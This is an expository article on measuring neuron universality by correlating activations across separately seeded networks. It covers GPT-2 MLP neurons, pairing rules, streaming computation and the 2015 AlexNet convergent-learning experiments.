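# Measuring neuron universality by cross-seed activation correlation

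## Neurons, training seeds and the question of counterparts

Neuron universality is the degree to which separately trained neural networks develop the same individual neurons. To measure it, researchers train several networks with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights. They run the networks on the same inputs and correlate each neuron's activity in one network with that of every neuron in another. Training probably produces a neuron reliably if it has a strongly correlated partner in each of the other networks, while a neuron without a partner may be an accident of a single run. Li and colleagues compared image-recognition networks in this way in 2015. The best-known application to language models is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons count as universal.

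### What a neuron computes

GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the hidden state at each position separately. In this literature, a neuron is one coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer. In an image network, it means one channel or unit.

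The whole MLP fits in one line:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the normalised hidden state, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. Neuron $j$'s input weights are one row of $W_{\text{in}}$. The network takes the dot product of these weights and $x$, adds the neuron's bias, and applies the nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get the neuron's activation. In GPT-2, $\sigma$ is the GeLU, $\sigma(z) = z\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The GeLU leaves clearly positive inputs almost unchanged (2 becomes about 1.95) and brings clearly negative ones close to zero (−3 becomes about −0.004). The network then multiplies the activation by the neuron's output weights, one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and adds the result to the hidden state. The input weights and bias therefore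 determine which tokens activate a neuron, and the output weights determine how its activation affects later layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all, and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096, or 98,304.

A neuron's activation vector lists its activation at every token of a long text. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English text. One neuron they describe is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical writing. If two models split the text into the same tokens, the entries of their neurons' vectors line up, so researchers can compare neurons across models without comparing weights. Models from different families often split text differently, which is one reason researchers have mostly compared models within a family.

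### What a change of seed alters

A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and usually the order of the training text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of the Pythia language models, nine for each of five sizes, with the same code, data and training settings as the originals. Only the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches changed. Their software shuffles documents before cutting them into training sequences, so two runs use the same documents but different sequences.

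The GPT-2 models in the universality studies come from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Stanford CRFM (2021) released five small and five medium models, each trained with its own seed for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web text.

Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed because they assumed this was the smallest possible change to a training run. If so, the similarity they measured is a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect between models that also differ in size, data or architecture. The assumption is reasonable for typical runs, though changing the seed can occasionally have a larger effect. Among the 410-million-parameter models, the largest that van der Wal and colleagues studied, two runs had sudden jumps in training loss and ended as outliers in accuracy.

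### Why the numbering carries no information

Neuron 17 in some layer of one model might respond to years. Nothing follows about neuron 17 in the same layer of a model from another seed, because the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. To see this, swap neurons 17 and 18: exchange their rows in $W_{\text{in}}$, their biases, and their columns in $W_{\text{out}}$. Each neuron still computes what it computed before and still makes the same contribution to the output, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For any reordering, written as a permutation matrix $P$,

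$$W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x + Pb_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}).$$

The first step holds because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and the second because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. This is the permutation symmetry that *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes as typical of neural networks. A layer of 3,072 neurons has 3,072! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 9,000 digits. Training favors none of these orderings, since the random initial weights follow the same distribution at every position. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point about attention heads, the parallel units of the attention module: even between models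 with the same architecture and data, a head's index within its layer does not indicate its function.

Some of the apparent difference between two trained networks is therefore only a difference in how their neurons are ordered. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) discusses a method called Git Re-Basin, which looks for a reordering of each layer in one network that aligns it with another. After the method reordered one of two independently trained image classifiers, a straight line between their weights passed only through networks with nearly the same error. That is good evidence that the two networks share structure, but it doesn't show which neuron corresponds to which. To find counterparts, researchers have to compare how individual neurons behave.

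### Pearson correlation

The usual measure of shared behaviour is the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors. For neuron $i$ in one model and neuron $j$ in another,

$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i - \mu_i)(v^j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ (now with subscripts) are the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activations, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. The value runs from −1 to 1. It is high when both neurons rise above their own averages on the same tokens.

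An invented example has five tokens: "She", "left", "in", "1970" and a full stop. Neuron A has activations 0, 0, 0, 4 and 1. Neuron B, in another model, has 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 8.5 and 2.5. A and B differ on every token, but their correlation is exactly 1 because each of B's values is twice A's plus 0.5. Neuron C has activations 0, 4, 0, 0 and 1. It has the same mean and spread as A but peaks on "left" instead of "1970", and its correlation with A is −0.33.

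The correlation between two neurons does not depend on the scale or offset of either one's activations. If $v^j$ becomes $cv^j + d$ with $c$ positive, its mean becomes $c\mu_j + d$, so $d$ cancels in the subtraction. The deviations from the mean and the standard deviation in the denominator are both multiplied by $c$, so $c$ cancels too. This is useful because a neuron that fires twice as strongly as another but has output weights half as large makes the same contribution to its network, and a measure sensitive to scale would miss the match.

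A high correlation does not prove that two neurons detect the same thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector. The two could correlate strongly over ordinary photographs because dogs have fur, even though they detect importantly different features.

### Axes, features and mixtures

Matching neurons one by one assumes that single neurons are sensible units to compare, which is not true of the individual coordinates in some parts of a network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that read them changes what every coordinate means but leaves the model's behavior the same. The hidden layer of an MLP does not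 allow this because the GeLU acts on each axis separately. A general rotation before the GeLU cannot be undone after it, and only special changes, such as reordering the neurons, preserve the function. Such a layer has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. This encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

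Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features of the input. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether some subtle common property might explain this, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts.

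A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network with five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

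Superposition is less certain in large language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis there. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. If superposition does occur, models trained from two seeds could spread the same features over their neurons differently, which is one of several proposed explanations for neurons that have no close match.

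### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues proposed three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative. The third, now known as the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. As evidence, they cited detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse detail, which they had found in four image networks with different designs. They described this evidence as anecdotal and left open whether such low-level visual features are typical or exceptional.

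Much of the practical value of interpretability research depends on whether the same circuits recur across models. Analyzing a single circuit can take months of skilled work. If circuits recur, researchers could build a catalogue of them and consult it for each new model. If every training run produces its own, Gurnee and colleagues argue, manual study of fine details makes less sense and the effort should go into automated methods that researchers can apply afresh to each model. They also had a more immediate reason to study universality, which was that it might help them find neurons with a single clear meaning, since neurons that recur across seeds might be the most likely to have one.

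The question remains open for most published findings. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) observes that when researchers identify a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium or in another seed of the same model. Trott treats this as a sampling problem. A study of one model is a sample of one from a large population of possible models, and researchers have no agreed basis for generalizing from it. In an example from *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), researchers who find a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease should not treat it as a definitive account of the disease until they have found it in several retrained copies of the model.

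### Four senses of "the same"

Two networks can be alike in one respect and unlike in another, and Gurnee and colleagues separate four senses of universality.

Functional universality is the extent to which two networks give the same predictions for the same inputs. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well different seeds agreed on multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5, although nearly all seeds had similar overall accuracy.

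The question of algorithmic universality is whether different networks reach their answers by the same steps. Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, has become a test case. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on this task learned entirely different circuits, an apparent counterexample to the universality hypothesis. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined such networks and found that their internal representations have equivalent geometry, which reopens the possibility that they share an algorithm. So the answer can depend on the level of description at which researchers compare the networks.

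Representational universality concerns whether different networks hold the same information, regardless of where they hold it. For example, every language model might keep track of a token's absolute position in the text. Van der Wal and colleagues found considerable stability in the information models hold, as simple classifiers that read grammatical and semantic properties from the models' internal states performed similarly across seeds.

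Implementation universality, the narrowest sense of universality, means that individual components, such as single neurons or attention heads, specialise in the same job in different networks. Cross-seed correlation of neurons addresses only this sense, though a matched pair also gives a little functional information, because the parts of the two networks that feed those neurons compute nearly the same output. Finding few or no matched pairs does not show that the networks differ in their predictions, their algorithms or the information they represent, because two layers could hold identical information in differently mixed neurons.

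## Pairing neurons by their highest correlation

A Pearson correlation compares two neurons. To test whether a neuron has a counterpart in another model, researchers also need a rule for choosing its partner from thousands of candidates. The GPT-2 studies use the simplest rule and choose the neuron in the other model that correlates most strongly with the original. That correlation is the neuron's maximum pairwise correlation, and the finding that 1 to 5 percent of neurons are universal is based on it.

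### From activations to a score

Gurnee and colleagues label their five models of each size a to e. They score the neurons of model a, the reference model, and look for matches among the neurons of the other four. They run the models on the same 100 million tokens, cut into passages of 512 tokens, and record each neuron's activation at every token except padding, line breaks and the marker that opens a passage.

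Leaving out the opening marker probably matters, because they counted 105 neurons that respond to it. Suppose two unrelated neurons vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens, but both jump to 50 at the marker that opens each 512-token passage. That one position would raise their correlation from 0 to 0.83.

Next they correlate every neuron in model a with every neuron in model b, which takes about 9.7 billion correlations for the 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium. Neurons can match across layers, so one in layer 5 can match one in layer 6. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), the image-network study that introduced two of the pairing rules described below, compared only units in the same layer.

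For each neuron in model a, they keep the highest of its 98,304 correlations with model b. They repeat the search in models c, d and e and average the four maxima. If $N(m)$ is the set of neurons in model $m$, and $M$ is the set of comparison models, the score of neuron $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\; \max_{j \in N(m)} \rho^{a,m}_{i,j}.$$

If a neuron's highest correlations across four other models are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, its score is their mean, 0.85. Even a neuron with no real counterpart will usually correlate somewhat with the best of many candidates, so Gurnee and colleagues subtract a random baseline before they call a neuron universal.

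A neuron can have a high average even if it has no counterpart in one of the models. A neuron with maxima of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.15 has the same score, 0.75, as a neuron that reaches 0.75 in all four models. In practice, the four maxima usually lie close together, so averaging loses little information in these models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by scoring each pair of models separately. They compare one GPT-2 small model with four others, which gives four sets of universal neurons.

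The score also leaves open whether a neuron's four partners resemble one another, since each comparison runs through model a. Correlations do set a limit here. For any three neurons $x$, $y$ and $z$,

$$\rho_{xz} \ge \rho_{xy}\,\rho_{yz} - \sqrt{(1-\rho_{xy}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}.$$

If a neuron correlates at 0.9 with its partners in models b and c, those partners must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. If it correlates with each at 0.7, the minimum is about −0.02, so the partners could be unrelated. A very high score is therefore good evidence that one type of neuron recurs in all five models. A moderate score is weaker evidence, because the neuron may overlap with different things in different models.

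### Three pairing rules on one matrix

Taking the maximum is only one way to form pairs. In an invented example, models a and b have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The best-match rule, used in the GPT-2 studies, takes the highest correlation in each row. Li and colleagues call this semi-matching. A1 and A2 both match B1, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.90, and A3 matches B3 at 0.30. B2 has no partner.

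A one-to-one matching uses every neuron exactly once and makes the total correlation as high as possible. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.88 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 2.08. Moving A1 from B1 to B2 lowers its correlation by only 0.04 and allows A2 to be paired with B1 at 0.90 instead of B2 at 0.40. A greedy procedure that fixed the highest correlation first would pair A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and reach only 1.62. The best-match total is 2.12, and as Li and colleagues point out, it can never be lower than the one-to-one total, because both rules maximise the same sum but only one-to-one matching prevents neurons from being shared.

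Three neurons can be matched in only six ways, which a person can check by hand, but checking every matching is infeasible for a layer of 3,072 neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) explains why an efficient search exists. The search can let each neuron in model a divide one unit of weight among the neurons in model b, provided that each neuron in model b also receives one unit in total. The sum of the correlations, each multiplied by its weight, is linear in the weights, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the region of allowed weights. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, these corners are exactly the one-to-one matchings, so linear programming can find the best matching without listing them all. Specialised methods also exist, such as the Hungarian algorithm, which *Model Merging* (2026), a work on combining trained networks, gives as an example.

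Exact matching still takes a lot of computation for a whole model. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), an exact assignment of 4,096 coordinates took a few seconds, but the worst-case time grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. GPT-2 medium has 24 times as many neurons, so matching them could take almost 14,000 times as long. For 8,192 or more coordinates, the paper's method uses greedy matching among each coordinate's 200 strongest candidates. In a test with 4,096 coordinates and a known answer, greedy matching recovered 94.7 percent of the correct ordering, while exact assignment recovered all of it. Separately trained models would probably be harder to match, because the correlation matrices in that test were close to pure reorderings. The best-match rule needs only one pass along each row of the correlation matrix.

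The rule of mutual nearest neighbours keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's most correlated partner. A1 and B1 qualify. A2 correlates most with B1, at 0.90, but B1 correlates most with A1, so A2 has no partner. A3 and B3 qualify with a correlation of only 0.30 because neither has a better candidate. The rule finds a pair even in a matrix of pure noise, since the largest value in any matrix is also the largest in its row and column. Researchers who use the rule therefore need to check separately how strongly each pair correlates.

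*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), a search for shared units in eight image models, used a looser rule in which each unit had to be among the other's five most correlated partners. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, normally require each neuron to be the other's single best partner. Loosening the rule adds pairs. In the example, if each neuron had to be among the other's top two partners, the number of pairs would rise from two to five, and one of the new pairs would be A2 and B2, which have a correlation of 0.40.

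The choice of rule affects how many neurons count as matched. With a threshold of 0.89, A1 and A2 both count under the best-match rule, only A2 counts under one-to-one matching, and only A1 counts under mutual nearest neighbours. No rule can give a neuron a higher correlation than its maximum, so at a fixed threshold the best-match rule always counts at least as many neurons in the reference model as the alternatives. A stricter pairing rule could therefore lower the share of universal neurons in the GPT-2 studies, but not raise it.

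### Duplicate neurons

The three rules differ most when a model has several neurons with nearly the same function. In the example, A1 and A2 both correlate with B1 at 0.90 or more, so the inequality above implies that they correlate with each other at about 0.66 or more.

Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that respond to one particular word, or part of a word, often have several such near duplicates in the same model. They compared the weights and found that few were exact copies. They suggest that the duplicates may respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones, or that they may compute the same feature with independent errors that partly cancel when later layers combine their outputs.

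Under the best-match rule, duplicate neurons in the reference model, a, can all share one partner in the comparison model, b. If model a has ten neurons for a certain word and model b has one, all ten can score highly. The count of universal neurons can therefore exceed the number of distinct functions that recur across models. Extra copies in model b have little effect, since each neuron in model a is scored only by its best match.

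One-to-one matching can pair only one of the ten neurons with their single counterpart. In an example from Li and colleagues, one image network uses six filters to represent human faces and another uses five. Five of the six may get good matches, but the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated filter. The matrix above avoids this because A1 has a correlation of 0.88 with B2, which leaves B1 for A2. If that correlation were 0.05, the best assignment would pair A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and A2's assigned correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.40. A low value under one-to-one matching can thus mean that both networks have a neuron but differ in how many copies they have.

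When several neurons have the same nearest neighbour, requiring matches to be mutual keeps at most one of them and drops the others from the count. *Rosetta Neurons* handled duplicates in a separate step, which matched a model with itself and clustered units that paired with each other, so that several units for "face" would count as one concept. For the models and datasets in that study, this typically left around 50 concepts.

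The best-match rule is the natural choice for finding out whether a particular neuron has a counterpart, because it doesn't matter if several neurons share the same one. One-to-one matching suits the stricter question of whether two layers are the same apart from the order of their neurons.

### The choice of reference model

The best-match score depends on which model is the reference. In the example, the neurons of model a have maximum correlations of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.30, which average 0.71. If model b were the reference, the maximum correlations would be 0.92, 0.88 and 0.30, which average 0.70. The difference is small here, but it can be large when the models differ in width.

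A sufficiently wide network will look similar to almost any other, because it has so many candidate neurons to match. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with three networks. X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common. Z has six neurons, and every neuron in X and Y has a perfect match in Z. The average best-match score is 0 between X and Y, but 1 between X and Z and between Y and Z.

Their alternative, soft matching, extends the divided weights to networks of unequal size. Each neuron in a network of $N_x$ neurons has a weight of $1/N_x$ to distribute, and each neuron in a network of $N_y$ neurons must receive exactly $1/N_y$, so no neuron can go unused. The soft-matching score between X and Z is therefore only 0.5, because half of X's weight has to go to neurons in Z that are unrelated to X. For networks of equal size, the score equals the average correlation under one-to-one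 matching, which is 0.69 in the matrix above.

Models that differ only in seed have the same width, so this bias cannot make one comparison model look better than another. It becomes a concern when researchers compare scores across model sizes, because each neuron in a larger model is compared with more candidates.

### Signed and absolute correlation

The maximum in the GPT-2 score is signed, so an exact opposite in the other model does not raise a neuron's score. In the earlier five-token example, neuron A had activations 0, 0, 0, 4 and 1, and its correlation with neuron C was −0.33. A neuron D with activations 4, 4, 4, 0 and 3 would always equal 4 minus A, so its correlation with A would be −1. If the other model contained only C and D, the maximum for A would be −0.33, from C.

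A and D arguably count as a match, because a later layer could recover A from D by multiplying by −1 and adding a constant, so the two neurons hold the same information. But A is active on the year "1970" and D is active on everything else, so it would be odd to call them the same detector. *Rosetta Neurons* defines a match as requiring positive correlation.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, use absolute correlation instead. Their Maximum Matching Unit score is the largest absolute correlation between a neuron and any neuron in the comparison system, so A would score 1. To test whether neurons with a single clear meaning are more likely to have counterparts elsewhere, they compared GPT-2 small with two other language models, several image models with one another, and neurons recorded in the visual cortex of two macaques. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) also uses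 absolute correlation, but combines it with one-to-one matching to compare features of multimodal language models. A neuron's largest absolute correlation is never lower than its largest signed correlation, so a threshold chosen for one score does not carry over to the other.

For neurons in GPT-2, the GeLU probably limits how much using the absolute value of the correlation would change the scores. Suppose two neurons have exactly opposite input weights and no bias. When the input to one GeLU is 2, the input to the other is −2, and the activations are about 1.95 and −0.05. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the two neurons' activations correlate at about −0.45. Negative biases weaken the correlation further, because both neurons are then inactive on most tokens. Even a pair with exactly opposite input weights would therefore have only a moderate absolute score.

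Sign matters more for hidden-state coordinates in some other models. Many recent transformers normalise the hidden state with RMSNorm, which divides it by its root mean square. Flipping the sign of one coordinate wherever the network writes or reads it would not change such a model's output, so a signed maximum would miss half of the true matches on average. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* therefore uses absolute correlation and then recovers the signs. Because the GeLU lacks this symmetry ($\sigma(-z) \neq -\sigma(z)$), the signed maximum is a reasonable choice for MLP neurons.

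The correlation score is computed only from activations, so it cannot detect when two neurons have opposite output weights. Gurnee and colleagues describe two neurons in one GPT-2 medium model whose output weights point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.886.

### Computing the correlations without storing the activations

The obvious way to compute the score would be to save every activation and correlate the saved vectors afterwards. For GPT-2 medium, that means saving the activations of 98,304 neurons on 100 million tokens, which takes about 39 terabytes per model at 4 bytes per number. Gurnee and colleagues give a much larger figure of 36 petabytes for two models. They probably wrote the wrong unit, because 39 terabytes is about 36 tebibytes (units of 2^40 bytes).

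They avoid the storage with a streaming algorithm, which updates a few totals as the text goes by and then discards the activations. It works because the correlation depends only on sums. For two neurons with activations $x_t$ and $y_t$ over $n$ tokens, and means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2 - n\bar{x}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2 - n\bar{y}^2}}.$$

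This gives the right answer for neurons A and C from the five-token example. Both have a mean of 1 and a sum of squares of 17. The full stop is the only token where both activations are nonzero, so the sum of products is 1. The numerator is 1 − 5 = −4 and the denominator is 17 − 5 = 12, so the correlation is −0.33, as found earlier.

The program keeps a running sum and a running sum of squares for each neuron, which takes four lists of 98,304 numbers for two models. It also keeps a running sum of products for every pair of neurons, one from each model, in a 98,304 by 98,304 matrix. For each batch of text, it runs both models, multiplies their two tables of activations together and adds the result to the matrix. After the last batch, it computes each pair's correlation from these sums and takes the maximum of each row.

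The matrix takes up about 39 gigabytes at 4 bytes per entry, roughly a thousandth of the space needed to store one model's activations. Its size does not depend on the length of the text, so a researcher could use ten times as many tokens without more memory.

The amount of arithmetic grows with the length of the text, because updating the matrix takes about 9.7 billion multiplications per token. GPT-2 medium has about 410 million parameters, and running it takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so comparing the neurons takes far more computation than running the models. Gurnee and colleagues had to repeat the comparison for each of four comparison models.

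The memory and arithmetic required both grow with the square of the number of neurons. For two models with a million neurons each, the correlation matrix alone would take up 4 terabytes. A program can save memory by handling one pair of layers at a time and keeping only the highest correlation found so far for each neuron, but the number of multiplications stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that future studies of larger models compare only adjacent layers, since the strongest matches tend to lie at similar depths. Comparing each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers only with the same layer in the other model and the layers directly before and after it would reduce the number of pairs to about 12 percent of the total. However, a neuron whose only counterpart lies several layers away would appear to have none.

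## Earlier experiments on image networks

Li and colleagues introduced the best-match and one-to-one rules to test whether networks that classify images equally well also learn the same features. As in the later GPT-2 studies, they ran several networks trained from different seeds on the same inputs and computed a correlation for every pair of units. They found close counterparts for many units near the input but for few in the deeper layers. Over the following eight years, other researchers extended the idea to groups of neurons, translation models, and vision models trained for quite different tasks.

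### Four copies of one image classifier

Li and colleagues trained four networks from different random initial weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks followed the architecture of AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors, called channels or filters, at every position in the image. The original AlexNet restricted the connections between some channels so that the network could run on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues dropped this restriction because they wanted to study only the groupings that arise in training.

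The four networks performed almost equally well. Their top-1 accuracies on the validation images were 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for the original AlexNet. Differences between their units are therefore unlikely to reflect one network having learned the task better than another.

To compare units, Li and colleagues ran the networks on the whole ImageNet validation set and recorded each channel's activation at every position. They compared units only within the same layer. Conv1 has a 55-by-55 grid of positions, so one photograph gives 3,025 values for each of its 96 channels.

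Li and colleagues report detailed results for one pair of networks, Net1 and Net2. In conv1, the best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, and for most units the best-match and one-to-one rules gave the same partner. They also looked at the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. The best-matched pairs were nearly identical detectors, while the worst-matched units had no recognisable counterpart.

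In conv1, 17 percent of Net1's units had no partner in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37 percent in conv2, 63 percent in conv3 and 92 percent in conv4, then fell to 75 percent in conv5. About 80 of the 96 channels in conv1 had such a partner, but only about 31 of the 384 in conv4. Li and colleagues write that the matches were best in conv1 and conv5, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages, since a larger share of units had partners in conv2 and conv3 than in conv5. The percentages are consistent with their other remark that conv1 and conv2 are more alike across networks than the three later layers.

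A correlation of 0.5 is a low threshold, since it means one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Li and colleagues did not estimate how high the best correlation would be by chance, and they do not state which pairing rule they used to calculate the percentages. If they used one-to-one matching, the best-match rule would leave fewer units without a partner. The percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those for GPT-2.

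The experiment also gave a practical reason to use a measure that doesn't depend on scale. In conv2, a detector for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in Net1, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 averaged about 27.

### A check with mutual information

Pearson correlation detects only linear relationships. Suppose one unit has activations 0, 1 and 2 on three images, and another has 1, 0 and 1. Their correlation is 0, although the first unit's activation determines the second's. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much the value of one variable reveals about another:

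$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the probability that the first unit has activation $a$ and the second has activation $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the probabilities of each activation on its own. If the units are independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$ and every logarithm is zero. For the two invented units, the mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the information in the second unit's activation.

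Li and colleagues compared matches based on correlation with matches based on mutual information, estimating the probabilities for the latter from 60,000 random samples. They sorted each unit's activations into bins that each held 5 percent of the values, with an extra bin for the many activations at or near zero. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 were the same under both measures, and the researchers concluded that correlation was an adequate measure.

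The agreement between correlation and mutual information is good evidence that the strongest matches do not depend on the choice of measure, but weaker evidence about the units without a partner. Two units that correlate at nearly 1 must also have high mutual information, so the two measures should agree on the strongest matches. A nonlinear counterpart would matter most for units with low correlations, and for those Li and colleagues report only that the results were qualitatively the same.

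### Predicting one unit from several

A unit without a single counterpart might still correspond to a combination of units. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear mapping that predicts each unit in one network from the units in the same layer of the other. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' normalised activations, the mapping $W$ minimises

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|.$$

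The first term is the prediction error. The second, an L1 or LASSO penalty, increases in proportion to the absolute size of each weight, which drives weak weights to exactly zero. With $\lambda = 0$, the mapping can use every unit in the layer, and as $\lambda$ grows, it uses fewer.

The average errors for three strengths of penalty were as follows.

| Layer | No penalty | Penalty of 0.001 | Penalty of 0.1 |
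|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

The strongest penalty probably removes nearly all the weights, so the last column shows roughly the error of a mapping that predicts nothing. In conv1, the unpenalised mapping cuts this error by about two thirds. Adding a penalty of 0.001 sets most of the weights to zero but barely increases the error. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the conv1 mapping used an average of 4.7 units to predict each unit, with an error of 0.235.

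In conv2, the mapping used only 2.5 units on average, but it removed about a quarter of the error, much less than in conv1, so the smaller number of units doesn't show that the correspondence is simpler. The mapping hardly worked in conv4, and in conv5 the unpenalised version did slightly worse than the version that predicts almost nothing.

Li and colleagues could not say whether the deeper layers differed between networks or whether the mapping had trained badly. Their results give some reason to suspect the training. In every layer, a mild penalty of 0.0001 gave a lower error than no penalty. An unpenalised mapping can use the same weights as a penalised one, so it should fit its training data at least as well. Either it had not finished training after 4,500 steps or it had overfitted.

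### Shared subspaces with different axes

From these results, Li and colleagues inferred that networks learn the same small subspaces but not the same axes within them. For example, suppose four neurons in one network are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Four neurons in another network each compute a mixture of them, using weights of equal size with signs chosen so that the mixtures are also uncorrelated. Every correlation between a neuron in one group and a neuron in the other is then 0.5 or −0.5. Yet a linear mapping can predict either group exactly from the other, because both groups span the same four-dimensional subspace along different axes.

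Li and colleagues connected this to an old debate over whether networks use a local code, with one unit per feature, or a distributed code, with each feature spread over many units. They took one-to-one matches as signs of a local code. Where a unit had no close match but a few units predicted it well, they called the code slightly distributed. A fully distributed code would have needed a dense mapping from most of the layer. They concluded that the first two layers mix local and slightly distributed codes.

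They also sorted the units of both networks into clusters by their correlations. One cluster had four units from Net1 and three from Net2 that all responded to green objects. However, the units in such a cluster do not necessarily span the same subspace in both networks. In conv3 to conv5, some clusters contained units from only one network.

The evidence for shared subspaces is therefore good in conv1, limited in conv2 and weak beyond that. Even in conv1, many units matched individually at correlations near 1, so they shared axes as well as a subspace. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical work on why networks trained on hard tasks become similar, still cites Li and colleagues for both individually similar features and shared subspaces with different axes.

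In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) directly tested whether the axes matter. They matched units one to one between image networks from different seeds, then randomly rotated one network's axes and matched again. If a layer's axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not change the scores. In ResNet-18, a more modern classifier, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. They were highest in the early layers, as in the 2015 study.

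The rotation result shows that a layer's axes are not wholly arbitrary, but it is compatible with the narrower claim about small subspaces. Rotating a whole layer mixes units from unrelated groups, which would lower the scores even if networks shared only the groups and not the axes within them.

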